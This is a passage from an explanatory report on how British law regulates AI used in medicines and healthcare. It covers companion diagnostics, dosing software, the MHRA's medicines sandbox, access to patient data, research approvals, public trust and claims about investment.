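| Drug-safety monitoring | No, if it only sorts reports and looks for patterns | Human Medicines Regulations 2012 | Slightly, through improvements to the Yellow Card scheme |
| Companion diagnostics | Yes | Medicines law, for the drug itself | Yes |
| Dosing software | Usually yes | Professional and NHS safety standards | Yes |

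Drug discovery is lightly regulated because a molecule must pass laboratory safety tests before anyone takes it. If a model picks a useless molecule, the company loses money. But when a company wants to use a model's prediction as evidence of safety, the MHRA has to decide whether the prediction is credible. It judges the evidence under medicines law and does not certify the software. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a seven-step method for assessing whether a model is credible for a stated use. A company that sells in both countries could use this method to organise its evidence.

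The company that holds a medicine's licence remains responsible for monitoring its safety, whatever software it uses. It must generally report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days. If an AI system classifies a report of liver failure as a minor complaint and nobody notices for a month, the company has missed the deadline and cannot pass the duty to its software supplier.

A drug company is most likely to become a device manufacturer by accident when it offers dosing software. An app that calculates a patient's dose of a blood thinner from test results is normally a device, while a digital copy of the leaflet's dosing table probably is not. Much treatment software is in class I today, so a company that offers a dose-calculating app with its medicine has a direct interest in the 2027 consultation on classification.

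### An algorithm that selects trial patients and becomes a companion diagnostic (invented)

A companion diagnostic is a test that identifies patients who are likely to benefit from a particular medicine or be harmed by it. For example, a company developing a lung cancer drug might also develop an algorithm that examines digital slides of tumours to predict who will respond.

1. **Research.** The company trains the algorithm on stored slides and past outcomes. Nobody's care depends on the results, so there are no device duties, but the company needs a lawful way to use the slides and records.
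2. **Testing on an earlier trial.** The company runs the algorithm in its own laboratory on slides from a finished trial. The patients have already had their treatment, so the position is the same.
3. **A new trial.** Only patients with a positive result can receive the drug. The algorithm now has a medical purpose, because its output helps to determine treatment. Device duties begin here, perhaps four years before the first sale. The company must also obtain MHRA authorisation and ethics approval for the drug trial.
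4. **Sale.** The MHRA licenses the drug for patients with a positive result. The algorithm is a separate product that needs its own UKCA or CE mark, and the surveillance duties for devices apply once it is on the market.

At step 3, the algorithm is a diagnostic under evaluation, so the manufacturer must prepare a formal statement about it and register with the MHRA. These duties can start at step 2 if the company already intends the algorithm to be a diagnostic and sends it to outside laboratories for evaluation. If the algorithm read CT scans instead of tissue slides, it would be a general device, and the 60-day notice for clinical investigations would normally apply.

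A tool that searched hospital records for adults with lung cancer who had not had chemotherapy would probably not become a device at step 3, because it would only apply criteria that doctors had written, and a research nurse would confirm each match. The cancer algorithm, by contrast, infers something about the patient's disease that no doctor has recorded.

British law has no separate category for companion diagnostics, and manufacturers can self-certify most in vitro tests. EU law puts companion diagnostics in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and requires an outside assessor to examine the test and consult a medicines regulator. Northern Ireland already applies EU law, and the draft British regulations follow it closely, so the company should prepare for outside assessment from the start.

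Algorithms also change faster than drugs. HTN reports that Lawrence Tallon of the MHRA told a parliamentary inquiry in June that regulation had assumed "a very long development time". If the trial lasts three years, the company may have a better version of the algorithm before the results arrive. It cannot simply sell that version, because the trial tested the drug on patients selected by the old version.

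Suppose the old version of the algorithm marks 300 of every 1,000 patients as positive, and 120 of them (40%) respond to the drug. The new version marks the same 300 and another 100, of whom 15 respond. The response rate among positive patients falls to 135 in 400, or about 34%, although the drug is the same. The update gives 15 more people a treatment that works and exposes 85 others to side effects for no benefit. The company should run both versions on stored slides from the trial and discuss the differences with the MHRA before switching. A predetermined change control plan for the algorithm should also require approval from whoever is responsible for the drug, who may work for a different company.

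The Commission's recommendations on classification, performance reporting and information for users apply to this product from step 3. They do not change the test for licensing the drug.

### The MHRA's sandbox for medicines development

The government has a separate regulatory sandbox for testing AI models that predict how the body absorbs and processes a medicine and whether the medicine may cause harm. Lord Vallance, the science minister, announced it on 9 June 2026, according to the MHRA (2026). The sandbox will also explore how clinical data could show the effects on groups that trials often under-represent, such as children and older people.

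The MHRA says about 90% of drugs fail during development, partly because existing methods cannot always predict how a drug will act in people. Adverse drug reactions send around 250,000 people to hospital in the UK each year. AI would prevent only some of these failures and reactions, since a drug can fail because it does not work, and a well-understood drug can harm a patient at the wrong dose.

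Toxicity models are also hard to judge by a single accuracy figure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs would damage the liver. A model that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 170 drugs, of which 90 are safe, and miss 20 harmful ones. Its predictions could help decide which drugs to test first but would be a poor reason to skip the tests. The model may also perform worse on new kinds of molecule. If a developer splits its data at random, closely related molecules can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the model look better than it is. For reasons like these, Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) says regulators need evidence of reproducibility, uncertainty and validation on outside data.

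The sandbox is for companies and researchers, and its first phase will include up to five AI approaches. In September, the MHRA was still gathering evidence for its design through the Beyond ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity) programme. The call for evidence closes on 22 December 2026. Organisations in toxicology, clinical research, biotechnology and AI can respond even if they do not yet use such AI models, and Business Quarter notes that the call creates no new compliance duties. A company with a toxicity model has more to gain from responding to this call than from commenting on the device recommendations.

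Bicknell wrote in the summer that the sandbox allows companies to test technologies "in real-world settings". The MHRA describes it more narrowly, as a "regulator-monitored virtual area" in which developers generate evidence. No hospital will treat patients with these models. "Real-world testing" better describes the MHRA's London sandbox, London Region I, which is for AI-enabled devices. A drug company might use London Region I for a dosing app or companion diagnostic. The company could apply to the AI Airlock for monitoring a device after launch.

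The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which represents drug companies, wanted the medicines sandbox to fit with the work of the CERSIs, a network of British centres that research regulatory science. It said the sandbox could be a step towards the "safe harbour" it had asked for. A safe harbour would presumably let a company show the regulator an imperfect model without the results counting against its drug, but the MHRA has not promised this. Before joining, a company should ask what happens if its model reveals a danger in a medicine that patients are already taking, because its ordinary safety-reporting duties would probably still apply.

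The sandbox may eventually help to reduce animal testing, but companies cannot yet replace animal studies with a model just because it has performed well. The MHRA is separately reviewing its approach to Module 4, the part of a licence application that reports laboratory and animal studies. The MHRA (2026) said in March that this review does not affect applications to start a clinical trial, so a company cannot rely on it to move from computer predictions to human trials with fewer animal studies.

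### Getting access to patient data

Developers need patient data to train and test AI, and the law treats this differently from using the data for the patient's own care. In 2017, the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app that warned of kidney injury. The app was meant to help patients, but testing it was not part of caring for the people whose records were used.

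A developer must satisfy two bodies of law. Under data protection law, it needs a lawful basis to use personal data and must meet a further condition to use health data. For the lawful basis, an NHS body or university often relies on its public task, and a company on its legitimate interests. Scientific research with suitable safeguards can meet the further condition, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that such research can be commercial.

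The second body of law is the duty of confidentiality that doctors owe their patients. Complying with data protection law does not remove this duty. A company that wanted 50,000 old chest scans and the matching diagnoses from three English hospitals would have three main options.

- **Consent** gives patients the most control and works well in a new trial. It is impractical for 50,000 old scans because many patients will have moved or died.
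- **Anonymous data** falls outside both bodies of law. But replacing names with codes is usually not enough, since a rare diagnosis, a date and a postcode may identify someone. Removing all three may make the data useless for the research.
- **Section 251 support** allows the use of confidential information without consent in England and Wales, if consent is impractical and anonymous data would not do. For research, the Health Research Authority (HRA) decides after advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group. Patients who have registered a national data opt-out are normally left out.

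The project may also need approval from a research ethics committee and permission from each hospital. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements, so a data set covering the whole UK requires more than one application.

The established way to get access to national data sets in England is to apply to NHS England, which increasingly provides it through a secure data environment. Researchers analyse the records on NHS computers and take away only results that staff have checked. An AI model is harder to export than a table of averages because it may contain traces of individual records, and somebody has to assess that risk first. A company should ask about exporting models before it pays for access, because it may not be able to take out the model it trains.

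In April 2025, the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service. The service is meant to give researchers a single point of access to national data, so that they don't have to negotiate with several bodies. Researchers will still need a legal basis for using the data. Applicants should check whether the new service or NHS England handles the data set they want.

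The National AI Commission's work on data mostly concerned devices already in use. At its third meeting, members discussed better access to patient and safety data for oversight after launch, according to the minutes. The final recommendations include information sharing, but none of those that HTN describes gives companies a new right to patient records, and neither do the first steps for which the government has set dates. A start-up's data plan should therefore work under the present rules.

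### When does AI work count as research?

Whether an activity counts as research affects which approvals a project needs and who decides on them. The Health Research Authority (HRA) decides section 251 applications for research, while the health secretary decides those for other purposes. The HRA told the Commission that organisations need greater clarity about when AI-related activities are research, which rules then apply, and how these fit with other regulatory routes.

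The HRA's existing test asks whether a project assigns patients to groups at random, changes their care from accepted standards, or aims to produce findings that apply elsewhere. It works well for a conventional trial, but an AI project can be harder to classify. If a hospital compares an AI tool's answers with 500 confirmed diagnoses to check that the tool works locally, that is normally service evaluation, which does not need ethics committee approval. If the hospital then publishes the results as evidence for other hospitals, the project looks more like research. If the manufacturer uses the same 500 cases to retrain its product, the hospital is also supplying data for commercial development, which its original permission may not cover.

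Calling everything research would be cautious, but it could discourage hospitals from checking their tools at all. Treating all retraining as routine maintenance would let companies avoid safeguards that patients expect. A better rule would be based on how the project affects patients and where their data go. Until the guidance improves, the hospital should list every planned use in advance, including publication and retraining, and ask the HRA about any it is unsure of.

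According to the Health Research Authority (HRA), the Commission recognises in its recommendations that the HRA has a role in explaining these requirements. The HRA already has a two-year plan to make guidance clearer and improve processes. This part of the response could help drug companies as well as device makers, and it needs no new law.

### The public's conditions

HTN reports that 61% of the self-selected respondents to the call for evidence disagreed that the present framework deals effectively with data governance and privacy. The Commission's wider engagement found that support for AI was "conditional, rather than automatic". Its chairs wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's edition of the report that people wanted AI introduced responsibly and equitably, with clear accountability and benefits that patients and staff could feel.

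These conditions go beyond legal compliance. A company can have a valid legal basis and still lose public support if patients learn about the project from a newspaper. In 2021, the NHS paused a plan to collect GP records centrally after more than a million people opted out of data sharing in one month. Opt-outs can make the data less representative, so an AI system may work less well for the people who trust the NHS least.

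ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that much innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions. The 2021 episode supports that argument as far as data are concerned. A developer can help by publishing what data it uses and why, involving patients before it applies, and agreeing what the NHS will receive in return, such as a lower price for the finished product.

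### Does the response make Britain more attractive to investors?

Attracting investment was part of the Commission's mission. When the government set up the Commission, the MHRA argued that clear rules would make the UK more attractive to technology investors, as Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* reported. Lawyers have made similar claims. Bicknell wrote that the medicines sandbox "will give companies the confidence to invest in innovation here".

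That sentence closely follows the MHRA's June announcement, which said the work would give companies "confidence to invest in innovation in the UK". The MHRA tied that promise to building a stronger evidence base and setting clear expectations, but has finished neither. Neither text names a company that has changed its plans. Both were published before the response, so they cannot show its effects.

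Better evidence would be investors saying that regulation had changed a particular decision, or British companies raising more money after the reforms than similar companies abroad. Two months after the response, it is too early to make that comparison. Even a good year for fundraising would not by itself show that the reforms had helped, because investors are putting money into AI companies in many countries.

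Large drug companies have given other reasons for their decisions. In September 2025, the American company MSD (Merck in the United States) cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London. It blamed a lack of investment in British life sciences and said governments undervalued innovative medicines. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge the same month. In December 2025, the UK agreed to pay more for new medicines and to limit the rebates drug companies pay the NHS, in a deal that spared British medicines from American tariffs. Tax, skilled staff and the speed of clinical trials also affect companies' decisions.

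A reform of clinical trials already affects drug companies directly. In the MHRA's announcement of its 2030 Strategy (2026), Matt Westmore of the HRA called it "the largest overhaul of clinical trials legislation for a generation", though this is not an outside judgement because the HRA helped to deliver it. Caixin's *英国官员谈AI时代药品监管审批* (2026) quotes an MHRA official as saying that some low-risk trials can be approved within 14 days. Approval is only one stage, however, and faster approval saves a company little time if the hospital then takes six months to sign a contract. The ABPI's chief executive, Richard Torbett, praised the strategy's "firm service guarantees" and described global competition as fierce.

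The investment claim is most plausible for small companies that make AI devices. If a start-up spends £300,000 a month and clearer rules bring its launch forward by six months, it needs £1.8 million less from investors before it can sell. A drug company saves little by having a companion diagnostic ready six months earlier if the drug trial still has three years to run. Some device companies could become less attractive to investors if reclassification moves their products out of class I. Before assuming that the response makes a company more valuable, an investor should ask which product the company sells, which recommendation would help it, and whether the company has enough cash to last until that recommendation takes effect.
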